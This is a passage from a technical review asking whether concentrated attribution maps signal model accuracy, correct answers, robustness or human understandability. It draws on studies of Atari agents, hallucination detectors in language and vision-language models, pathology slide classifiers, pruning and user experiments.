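The algorithms later diverged. DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, so the difference in their maps did not reflect a difference in performance. It did predict how the algorithms would respond when Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had little effect on any of the four.

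Part of the difference came from the size of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. Larger buffers raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers were less affected by the change of colour, though this effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

In Pong, relevance moved between objects in a regular order as agents trained. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) found in three versions of the game that relevance on the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the time its score rose. The 2025 study found the same, and also found that relevance was earlier on the displayed scores, then on the ball, and then on the opponent's paddle.

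These trajectories do not show whether entropy rose or fell, because an object's share of relevance does not determine how many pixels hold it. The ball in Breakout covers a few pixels, while the bricks form a wide band across the screen. Attribution spread evenly over 10 pixels has an entropy of 2.3 nats, and over 1,000 pixels it has 6.9. If an agent's relevance moves from the ball to the bricks, its map could therefore become more diffuse even as a single type of object accounts for a growing share of the relevance.

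## Whether a concentrated map signals a correct answer

Concentration may not separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, even if longer training makes its maps more concentrated on average. Several research groups have tried to use concentration to tell right answers from wrong ones. They usually hypothesize that a model that has learned to answer a question relies on a few relevant parts of the input, while one that hasn't relies a little on everything. High entropy would then be a sign of error, even when nobody knows the correct answer.

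### What an error detector has to beat

The simplest detector computes the entropy of each answer's map and flags the answer as wrong if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones, and a result at a single threshold shows only one such trade-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that entropy separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly.

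A fair test also needs the base rate, the share of all answers that are right. If 90% of answers with low-entropy maps are right, but so are 90% of all answers, low entropy doesn't help identify the right ones.

The last requirement is to compare the map's entropy with the model's own confidence. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next, so each answer already comes with a measure of confidence. An attribution map usually takes extra computation, so its entropy is useful only if it detects errors better than the output probabilities do, or detects errors that they do not.

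### The FastRM threshold

In *FastRM*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. A standard gradient-based method took about 14 minutes to compute maps for a 100-token answer, so they trained a small network to predict in 0.35 seconds which of the 576 image patches matter.

They computed the entropy of these predicted maps for 10,000 questions from VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. LLaVA answered 74% of them correctly. They averaged the entropy of the right answers and of the wrong answers and set the threshold halfway between the two averages. This put 63% of the answers below the threshold. On another 10,000 questions, 84% of the answers below the threshold were right, compared with 59% of those above it. Assuming the same 63% split, 1,000 answers would divide as follows:

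| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 529 | 101 | 630 |
| Above the threshold | 218 | 152 | 370 |
| All answers | 747 | 253 | 1,000 |

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues note that above the threshold the model is almost as likely to be wrong as right. The base rate is a better comparison than 50%. Accuracy above the threshold is 15 points lower than the base rate, and accuracy below the threshold is 10 points higher, so the entropy carries some information about errors.

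The threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones. Joining this one point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.65, though the area under the full curve could differ. The threshold could help someone decide which answers to check first. But if it were used to judge each answer right or wrong, it would be correct 681 times in 1,000, while calling every answer right would be correct 747 times.

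With thresholds set in the same way, 83% of low-entropy answers were right on GQA, another set of questions about pictures, and 86% were right on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of all answers on either set, so we can't tell whether the threshold helped. It also doesn't report results across a range of thresholds or compare entropy with LLaVA's output probabilities. One could make that comparison by taking the 63% of VQA answers with the highest output probability and checking whether more than 84% of them are right.

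It is also unclear what the entropy measures. The small network outputs a probability that each patch is relevant. If its predictions are uncertain, many patches can get middling probabilities, which raises the entropy even if LLaVA relied on only a few patches. The paper also mentions estimating a probability density before computing the entropy, but doesn't make clear whether the formula uses each patch's share of the relevance or the distribution of score values. The second would be closer to histogram entropy.

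### Entropy and false answers in language models

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, compared maps with output confidence. They studied hallucinations, defined as factually wrong answers, in six language models from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families. The questions came from the quiz collection TriviaQA and three template-based sets about capitals, company founders and places of birth. Accuracy varied widely. Falcon-40B, for instance, correctly answered 67% of the TriviaQA questions but only 6% of those about places of birth.

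They expected wrong answers to have higher attribution entropy, and illustrated this with two questions. Falcon-40B correctly named Malta as the island where the resort town of Sliema lies, and its Integrated Gradients map was concentrated on "town" and "island". When the model wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the Scottish hero made guardian of Scotland in 1297, the map was spread over the whole question. But the first map is also odd, because it wasn't concentrated on "Sliema", the word that identifies the island.

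Across the full datasets, wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones on TriviaQA but slightly lower entropy, on average, on the three template sets. A threshold that flags high entropy would therefore tend to flag wrong answers on TriviaQA and right answers on the template sets.

Snyder and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect wrong answers from different kinds of information about the model. The table gives the range of areas under the ROC curve across the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

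| Information given to the classifier | Lowest area | Highest area |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients map | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Attention weights | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Activations inside the network | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The output probabilities predicted correctness better than the map in all 24 combinations. A classifier given all four kinds of information did no better than classifiers given only one, so the maps did not appear to add anything the other sources lacked.

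These classifiers took the whole map as input and were trained on limited data, so entropy alone might still do better on some datasets. The maps also explained only the first token of each response, which was a line break 96% of the time. Most maps therefore explained why the model started a new line, not why it named a particular person or place. However, preliminary experiments with other tokens brought no meaningful improvement.

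### Using entropy to decide when to look something up

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DioR*, turned the same hypothesis into part of a working system. DioR is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives documents from an outside source to help it answer. Its early detector decides whether to fetch documents before the model starts writing. It works as follows:

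1. Integrated Gradients scores each token of the question.
2. The system computes the entropy of the scores.
3. A small recurrent network converts the entropy into a probability that the model will answer wrongly.
4. If the probability is above 0.5, the system retrieves documents. Question tokens with above-average scores become candidate search terms.

A second detector, which does not use attribution entropy, looks for false statements while the model is writing and can also trigger retrieval.

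In the description of the early detector, the entropy formula has an extra minus sign, so it gives the negative of the entropy. This is harmless if the recurrent network is trained on the same quantity it later receives. More seriously, the description is inconsistent about the network's inputs. In the definition of the trigger, the network receives only the entropy, but in the training procedure it also receives the model's answer and the reference answer. The training label depends on whether the model's answer contains the reference answer, so a network that receives both could learn the label without using the entropy. The reference answer is also unavailable for new questions.

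The entropy is not normalised either, so it partly reflects the length of the question.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues tested each detector's contribution by removing it. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, except for StrategyQA, where they are precision.

| Dataset | Full system | Without early detector | Without second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.6 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
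| HotpotQA | 27.4 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| IIRC | 20.1 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| StrategyQA | 65.9 | 65.2 | 64.6 |

Removing the early detector lowers scores by 0.7 to 1.0 points, or about seven to ten of the roughly 1,000 questions in each dataset. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because it removes the whole early step. Retrieving documents early might help regardless of how the system chooses the questions. A test of the entropy itself would keep early retrieval but trigger it at random, or by the model's output confidence, as often as the entropy triggers it.

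The researchers made this kind of comparison for the second detector by replacing it with a rule that retrieves documents when a token's probability falls below 0.5. The replacement lowered the scores by 1.3 to 5.1 points, but it didn't test attribution entropy. They also plotted the entropies for right and wrong answers and described the difference as subtle.

### Concentrated maps for objects that are not there

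Some recent methods for vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, also treat a diffuse map as a warning sign. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats attention spread widely over the picture as a sign that a statement lacks visual support. It combines this with three other signals, including the entropy of the output probabilities, so a good result for the combination would not show that attention entropy helped. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) measures the spread of attention over whole objects instead of patches. Both methods use attention weights instead of attribution maps.

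*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* reports evidence against the assumption. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each reasoning step, they estimated how much hiding each region of the picture would lower the probability of the text. Hiding regions one at a time would have been slow, so they trained a linear formula to predict the effect from attention weights.

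On POPE, hallucinations, which involved objects absent from the picture, had an average concentration of 0.228. Correct answers averaged 0.209, and reasoning failures, in which the object was plausible but the answer was wrong, averaged 0.196. A detector that flags diffuse maps would therefore catch some reasoning failures but tend to miss hallucinations. The groups also overlap heavily, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.06. If the scores were normally distributed, a random hallucination would have a more concentrated map than a random correct answer only about 60% of the time.

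An appendix to the same paper reports the opposite pattern, in which maps often become diffuse when the model writes something the picture does not support, and suggests entropy as a warning signal. This observation comes from looking at examples, so the measurements on POPE are stronger evidence. But the linear formula was fitted only to cases where the model answered correctly, and its predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through incorrect reasoning. Part of the difference in concentration could therefore come from errors in the maps.

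The attribution's movement between steps separated the groups better. Kang and colleagues divided the total distance the attribution travelled by the distance between its start and end points. This ratio averaged 5.6 for correct answers, 8.0 for hallucinations and 9.4 for reasoning failures, so it was higher on average for both kinds of error. After 30% of the reasoning, the ratio predicted failure with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69.

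### Entropy along a chain of thought

A threshold is harder to choose if the usual level of entropy changes during an answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured this in four reasoning models on five sets of problems. They divided each problem and the model's written reasoning into short units, removed one unit at a time, and recorded how the probability of each later unit changed. This gives every unit of the output its own attribution map over everything before it.

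The normalised entropy of these maps varied in three ways:

- **Model:** DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3-8B generally had the highest entropy, followed by the ordinary Qwen3-8B.
- **Dataset:** On mathematics and logic puzzles, entropy started high and soon dropped. On the two sets of general knowledge and science questions, it did not.
- **Position:** After the opening, entropy mostly stayed level or rose gradually, then fell sharply at the end. On the logic puzzles, it peaked just before the fall.

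A fixed entropy threshold would therefore flag more steps from one model than from another, and more steps in the middle of an answer than at its end, even if all the steps were equally reliable. Researchers could instead compare each step's entropy with the usual value for the same model, type of problem and position. It is still unknown whether an unusually high value indicates a mistake, because Wei and colleagues did not compare entropy with correctness, which they leave to future work.

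Normalising the entropy does not remove the effect of position. A step that depends equally on five earlier units has a normalised entropy of 0.70 if there are ten earlier units, but 0.35 if there are 100. With the same threshold, the detector could flag the step in the first case and pass it in the second.

### Relevant regions and wrong answers

A model can also answer wrongly when its map highlights the right part of the picture. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that was asked what kind of truck a picture showed. Its attention map highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" when the truck was a dump truck.

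Ray and colleagues compared a model's attention maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so agreement with human attention barely differed between right and wrong answers. Attention maps may not faithfully show what the answer depended on. Still, there is little reason to expect a map's entropy to distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better, since entropy ignores which regions hold the attention.

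Participants more often expected the model to be right when its map highlighted relevant regions, but they predicted whether it would be right no more accurately with the maps (56.87%) than without them (57.18%).

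## Accurate models with diffuse maps and faulty models with concentrated ones

For some tasks, the most accurate possible model has a maximally diffuse map. Suppose a model must work out whether a hidden quantity is +1 or −1, each equally likely, from the readings of sixteen instruments. Each reading is half the quantity plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

One model uses only the first measurement, f(x) = x₁, and answers with its sign. Its gradient is 1 for that measurement and 0 for the other fifteen, so its map has an entropy of 0. If the true sign is +1, the model is right whenever the noise is above −0.5, which happens 69% of the time. By symmetry, it is also right 69% of the time when the true sign is −1.

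Another model averages all sixteen measurements. Its gradient is 1/16 for each, so the entropy is at its maximum of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The signal in the average is still 0.5, but averaging sixteen independent noise terms reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√16, or 0.25. The model is wrong only when the noise is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 98% of the time.

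| Measurements averaged | Entropy (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 84% |
| 9 | 2.20 | 93% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 98% |

No other weighting does better than equal weights. A weighted sum of the measurements is right with probability Φ(0.5 × Σwᵢ / √Σwᵢ²), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the weights is largest when the weights are all equal. More complicated rules cannot do better, because the log odds in favour of +1 equal the sum of the sixteen measurements.

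The result also holds when Integrated Gradients replaces plain gradients. Chalasani and colleagues prove that when a model applies a function to a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients gives each feature credit in proportion to its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the one-measurement model still has an entropy of 0. The averaging model's entropy now varies with the measurements, with a mean of about 2.5.

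Both maps are faithful, so the attribution method is not at fault. High entropy does not indicate a good model either. If all sixteen instruments recorded only noise, a model that averaged them would have the same gradient entropy of 2.77 and would be right half the time.

### Tasks with evidence in many places

Some tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, require every input. Suppose sixteen inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and the task is to find the sign of their product. The model f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₆ is always right. Its gradient for each input is the product of the other fifteen, which always has absolute value 1, so the map again has the maximum entropy. A model that ignored even one input would be right only half the time, because the missing input reverses the answer in half the cases.

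Textures are closer to the sixteen measurements. Every patch in a photograph of gravel or woven cloth contains similar evidence, and a model that combines many patches is less likely to be misled by an unusual one. Evidence can also be spread across a scene, as Samek and colleagues noted. A kitchen is recognisable from its sink, cupboards, tiles and kettle together, even if each also appears in other rooms.

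When cues are redundant, accuracy may not constrain entropy at all. If all sixteen instruments shared the same noise, their measurements would be identical, so using one (entropy 0) or averaging all of them (entropy 2.77) would give 69% correct answers either way. If the noises had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would raise accuracy only to 75%.

### Diffuse maps and good performance in practice

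The brain-decoding study by Bok and colleagues reports both entropy and performance for the same models. The four robust versions of CLIP came from FARE and TeCoA, each at two strengths. The researchers checked how often the description a decoder predicted from a brain scan was closest to that of the right picture.

| CLIP version | Normalised entropy | Gini index | Correct, NSD | Correct, GOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
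| Standard | 0.991 | 0.234 | 23% | 29% |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.990 | 0.236 | 31% | 42% |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.989 | 0.247 | 33% | 52% |
| FARE-2 | 0.989 | 0.252 | 34% | 34% |
| FARE-4 | 0.987 | 0.266 | 37% | 37% |

NSD and GOD are collections of brain scans with 982 and 50 test pictures, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time on NSD and 2% on GOD. The maps come from covering squares of the NSD pictures, and the entropy, Gini and NSD figures are averages over the same four people. The FARE-4 decoder found the right picture 37% of the time even though its maps were nearly as diffuse as possible. Part of this diffuseness comes from the method, because covering squares up to 65 pixels wide spreads the effect of one detail over many positions.

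A digitised microscope slide of tissue can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, so models that classify these slides cut them into patches, compute features for each patch, and combine the features. Some designs fix in advance how concentrated the patch weights are. Mean-pooling gives every patch the same weight, so the weights have maximum entropy. Max-pooling keeps only the most significant features. Attention-based models instead learn a weight for each patch.

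*AEM* (Zhang, Shui and colleagues, 2024) tested all three designs on two public collections, CAMELYON-16 and CAMELYON-17, and an in-house collection, LBC. It also tested a model trained with a reward for high entropy in its attention weights. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Design | CAMELYON-16 | CAMELYON-17 | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0.956 | 0.722 | 0.829 |
| Mean-pooling | 0.569 | 0.751 | 0.827 |
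| Attention | 0.945 | 0.853 | 0.831 |
| Attention with entropy reward | 0.967 | 0.883 | 0.874 |

On LBC, mean-pooling and max-pooling performed equally well, although their attribution maps were near opposite extremes of concentration. On CAMELYON-16, mean-pooling was barely better than chance, likely because the relevant tissue often occupies a tiny fraction of a slide and averaging over all patches dilutes its signal.

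The entropy reward improved the attention-based model on all three collections. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found, also rose from 0.914 to 0.951 on CAMELYON-16 and from 0.522 to 0.638 on CAMELYON-17. A very strong reward would turn the model into mean-pooling, so Zhang and colleagues chose the reward's strength by performance on validation data.

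They had added the reward after noticing that, on LBC, the model was more often right on slides with higher attention entropy. Slides with more patches can have higher entropy, which may explain part of this pattern. But they also found a moderate positive correlation between entropy and performance across training runs with different random seeds, and differences between slides are less likely to explain that.

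*ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that overly concentrated attention harms these models. It attributes the concentration to the softmax, which turns patch scores into weights. For scores of 5, 3 and −3, the softmax gives weights of 88%, 12% and 0.03%, so the second patch counts for little despite its high score. *ASMIL* instead passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off near 0 and 1, and divides each result by their total, which gives 50%, 48% and 2%.

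The method uses the sigmoid in a slowly updated copy of the attention module and trains the main model to match the copy's weights. Adding it to existing models raised F1 scores by up to 10.73%. It also steadies the weights, which otherwise fluctuate during training, so the gain may not come from lower concentration alone.

The weights in both slide studies are parts of the model, not attributions, and a patch's weight can differ from its contribution to the output. The weights are still evidence against a general rule that accurate models use few parts of the input.

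### Shortcuts with concentrated maps

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In the sixteen-measurement example, suppose each training case also has a tag that always matches the true sign. If a model uses only the tag, its map has an entropy of 0 and it is right 100% of the time on test data from the same source. On data where the tag is absent or random, it can only guess, so it is right 50% of the time. The averaging model, whose map has an entropy of 2.77, is right 98% of the time in both settings. Choosing the model with the lower entropy, or the higher accuracy on the original test data, would therefore select the one that fails without a reliable tag.

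The horse classifier is a documented case of reliance on a source tag, since its decision weakened when researchers cut the tag out. But only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so a classifier that relied on it alone would have missed most of the horses. The classifier must have used other evidence for many of the pictures without it.

An average can therefore hide a shortcut. If the maps had an entropy of 2 nats for pictures with the tag and 5 nats for the others, the average over all horse pictures would be 4.4, close to the value for pictures without the tag. Looking at the most concentrated maps individually would be more likely to reveal the shortcut.

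In a related case, the Breakout agents with most of their relevance on the bricks lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. Relevance on the bricks may still be spread over many pixels, so this is an example of reliance on one kind of object rather than of low entropy.

In medicine, a concentrated map may lie outside the diseased tissue. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared classifiers' maps with experts' outlines of tumours. The highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 25.5% of cases for the best combination of model and method, and in fewer than 10% for many others. The maps changed greatly when the researchers replaced the deeper layers' weights with random values, so they depended on what the models had learned. The researchers warn against treating the maps as evidence that the models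 use tumour tissue. The results don't establish that the models use a shortcut either, since the maps may misplace the evidence or the surrounding tissue may be informative.

A map that highlights a possible shortcut can also mislead. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained models on captioned pictures, so that a model could rely on the caption, the picture or both. Fifty people used the models' maps to judge whether the caption or the picture mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case they judged the caption more important, although the model relied more on the picture. Removing or changing the suspected cue is a better test than looking at the map.

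### Adversarial training

Chalasani and colleagues measured how adversarial training changed both concentration and accuracy on three image datasets and two tabular datasets, one describing mushrooms and the other emails. The table gives the differences from ordinary training, with attributions computed by Integrated Gradients.

| Data | Change in Gini index | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
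| Handwritten digits | +0.06 | −0.8 |
| Clothing | +0.06 | −4.7 |
| Colour photographs | +0.081 | −0.57 |
| Mushrooms | +0.06 | −2.5 |
| Emails | +0.17 | −0.9 |

On all five datasets, the maps became more concentrated while accuracy on unaltered data fell, but the sizes of the two changes were not closely related. The Gini index rose equally for digits and clothing, but accuracy fell almost six times as much for clothing. For emails, an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights raised the Gini index by 0.15 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

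Chalasani and colleagues explain the effect mathematically for one-layer models. In their analysis, an adversary may change each feature by up to ε to mislead the model, and a feature's strength is its average value when multiplied by the true label of +1 or −1. If ε is larger than the strength of a group of features, the adversary can reverse them, so training on average pushes their weights towards zero even though the features are useful on unaltered data.

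In a variant of the sixteen-measurement example, guarding against an adversary concentrates the map but lowers accuracy on unaltered data. One measurement has a strength of 0.5 and the other fifteen each have a strength of 0.3, with the same noise as before. The best model for unaltered data weights each measurement by its strength. Its gradient entropy is 2.76, and it is right 90% of the time. Against an adversary with ε = 0.4, the best weighted sum uses only the strongest measurement. Its entropy is 0, and it is right 69% of the time on unaltered data.

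Under attack, the model with concentrated maps is right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the model with diffuse maps. The concentrated maps are therefore a sign of greater robustness, but the model that produces them is much less accurate in ordinary conditions, so which model is better depends on whether an adversary is present.

Later experiments show that adversarial training does not always concentrate the maps. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 networks to recognise American and German traffic signs. On the American signs, adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the attribution method, while accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.5%. On the German signs, it raised the index by 0.01 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

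Suwal and colleagues suggest that their maps may not have become sparser because their images were small. This is doubtful, because Chalasani and colleagues also used small images, 28 or 32 pixels wide. Stronger adversarial training did not produce the expected increase in the Gini index either. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 made the maps of the American signs look sparser to the researchers, but the Gini index was still 0.01 to 0.03 lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy fell from about 97% to 93%.

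### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. A smaller network has fewer connections through which to use its input, so pruning might be expected to produce sparser maps. Suwal and colleagues tested this by pruning the traffic-sign networks either before or after training. The table shows their results for one form of pruning, which removes 10% of the units in each layer except the last. The ranges cover the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

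| Network and signs | When pruned | Change in Gini index | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, American | Before training | −0.25 to −0.21 | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| VGG-16, American | After training | 0.00 | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16, German | Before training | −0.04 to −0.02 | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-18, American | After training | −0.02 to 0.00 | 98.3% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-18, American | After training, then retrained | −0.02 to 0.00 | 98.3% | 99.4% |

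The two ResNet-18 rows show most clearly that accuracy can change while concentration barely does. Retraining the pruned network raised its accuracy by more than ten points, but the Gini index stayed within 0.02 of its original value, so no one could have detected the improvement from the index alone.

Concentration and accuracy did fall together in the VGG-16 networks pruned before training, but the size of the fall in the index was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. The index fell at least five times as much for the American signs as for the German ones, while accuracy fell by similar amounts, 6.3 and 5.5 points.

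A second study by the same group found sparser maps after pruning. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a collection of photographs in ten categories. They then repeatedly removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the network, until 70% of the weights were gone.

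| Weights removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| 10% | 83.1% |
| 20% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 85.6% |
| 50% | 85.0% |
| 70% | 84.0% |

The Gini index of the gradient maps peaked at about 10% pruning, where accuracy was lowest. The index of the Integrated Gradients maps peaked at about 20%. Accuracy peaked at 30%, after both indices had peaked. These differences in accuracy are small and could be partly random, but the results provide no evidence that the most accurate network has the most concentrated maps.

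The network's internal features also changed while its accuracy held steady. The researchers extracted the visual patterns that mattered most for the category "parachute". In the unpruned network, these were mainly brightly coloured canopies against the sky. At 70% pruning, the top pattern still included parachutes, but most of the others mixed in unrelated textures, text and structures. This check covered one category and relied on visual judgement. If the result holds more widely, neither accuracy nor a concentrated map is enough to show that a network has learned coherent features.

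### When entropy may still be informative

A more defensible claim is that entropy may help compare models of the same architecture on a task where the evidence occupies a small part of the input. The maps of such models are less likely to differ in concentration merely because of the models' design. If a map is faithful and spreads attribution widely on such a task, the model must be using irrelevant features.

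Even then, the lowest entropy is not necessarily best. Suppose only four of the sixteen measurements contain the signal, each with a strength of 0.5, and the other twelve are pure noise.

| Measurements averaged | Entropy (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One with the signal | 0 | 69% |
| All four with the signal | 1.39 | 84% |
| All sixteen | 2.77 | 69% |
| Four without the signal | 1.39 | 50% |

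The best model's entropy is ln 4, which matches the amount of useful evidence. Models with much lower or higher entropy are less accurate, and the two extremes are equally accurate. A model with an entropy of ln 4 can still use the wrong measurements. Lower entropy is a good sign only if the models being compared all use the relevant features and differ in how much they also use irrelevant ones.

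On CAMELYON-16, where the useful evidence appears to be compact, the more concentrated max-pooling slide classifier far outperformed the mean-pooling one. But the attention-based classifier improved when the reward pushed its entropy up, which suggests that it had been using too few of the relevant patches.

The CLIP versions offer some support for the restricted claim. They share an architecture, and Bok and colleagues used the same pictures and attribution method for all of them. On NSD, the five versions rank in the same order by Gini index as by accuracy, with standard CLIP lowest and FARE-4 highest. The differences in entropy fit this pattern but are tiny.

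The order does not hold on GOD, where both TeCoA versions beat both FARE versions despite having lower Gini indices on NSD. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of concentration from the effect of robust training, which may have changed the maps and improved the decoding independently. Bok and colleagues note that brain scans may also reflect background context, so the evidence in this task may not be compact.

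Comparing models by entropy requires matching their training length as well as their architecture, because entropy in Chou's vision transformers seemed to follow training length more closely than it followed accuracy. The comparison also requires independent evidence of where the useful features are, such as expert outlines confirmed by tests on altered images, and a check that performance holds up when likely shortcuts are removed.

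Researchers would then have to confirm the relationship between entropy and accuracy in a sample of models whose accuracy is known before applying it to others. This limits its practical value, because the labelled images needed to confirm it can usually measure the other models' accuracy directly. Entropy would be most useful where new labels are expensive, for example when a hospital has tested several versions of a classifier against expert diagnoses and wants to decide which of many later versions to test next.

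## Whether sparse maps help people understand a model

A concentrated map might make a model easier for a person to understand, even if it is weak evidence of how good the model is. Bhatt and colleagues wanted maps to have low entropy because people cannot process much information at once. The best-known version of this idea comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, point out that one item can be a "chunk" with several parts. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

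Viewers group pixels into chunks, which weakens the link between entropy and mental effort. If 2,000 neighbouring pixels cover a dog's head and share the attribution equally, the entropy is 7.6 nats, but a viewer sees one thing. Seven equally strong pixels scattered across the picture look like seven unrelated dots, even though their entropy is only 1.9 nats. Miller's argument therefore suits a list of named features better than a map of pixels.

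Some evaluations assume, without testing it on people, that concentrated maps are easier to understand. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) treats low entropy as a sign that an explanation is easy to understand. Its test of whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do uses a second trained model instead of a person. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, measures sparsity as the ratio of a map's highest value to its average, and links a high ratio to easier comprehension and greater trust.

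Understanding can mean at least three things: quickly seeing what a map highlights (legibility), predicting what the model will output for a new input, or noticing when an output is wrong or depends on something it shouldn't. Mesgari and colleagues call legibility a precursor of understanding, not understanding itself. Experiments have found that shorter explanations affect the three outcomes differently.

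### Ease of reading

Lage and colleagues tested the effect of explanation length. They wrote rules by hand for recommending food or medicine to fictional aliens, and each explanation had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants used the explanation to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation. The researchers recruited 150 people for each topic and analysed data from those who passed the practice questions, 59 for food and 69 for medicine.

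People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line of explanation. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant for only one topic, and the paper's text and table differ on which one. People also rated longer explanations as harder to use, but length had no significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports a similar pattern from an earlier round of these experiments.

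Each newly defined concept slowed people down by about six seconds, more than an extra line did. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when these concepts were written into longer lines than when separate lines defined them, so breaking an explanation into shorter pieces made it slower to use.

The experiment may understate the effect of length on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so a harder explanation would mostly slow people down. The practice questions also screened out many people who might have struggled.

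### Predicting the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that a short explanation can help people predict a model's output. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten typical apartments in the main comparison, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

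People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. The reported statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other three groups' error. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. Both results held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, though the researchers had not planned the analysis of the eight-weight group.

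*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that these results do not carry over to modern models, because people can predict a linear model's output with simple multiplication. The two visible weights and a constant also made up the whole linear model, whereas a map that highlights two features of a deep network's input usually omits something that affects the output.

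*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) ran a similar test with attribution maps and 1,150 participants. People studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice with more examples. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions and had nothing to do with the model.

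Each of the three tasks used a different model. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, the second sorted leaves from two plant families, and the third often confused two species of fox. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
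|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
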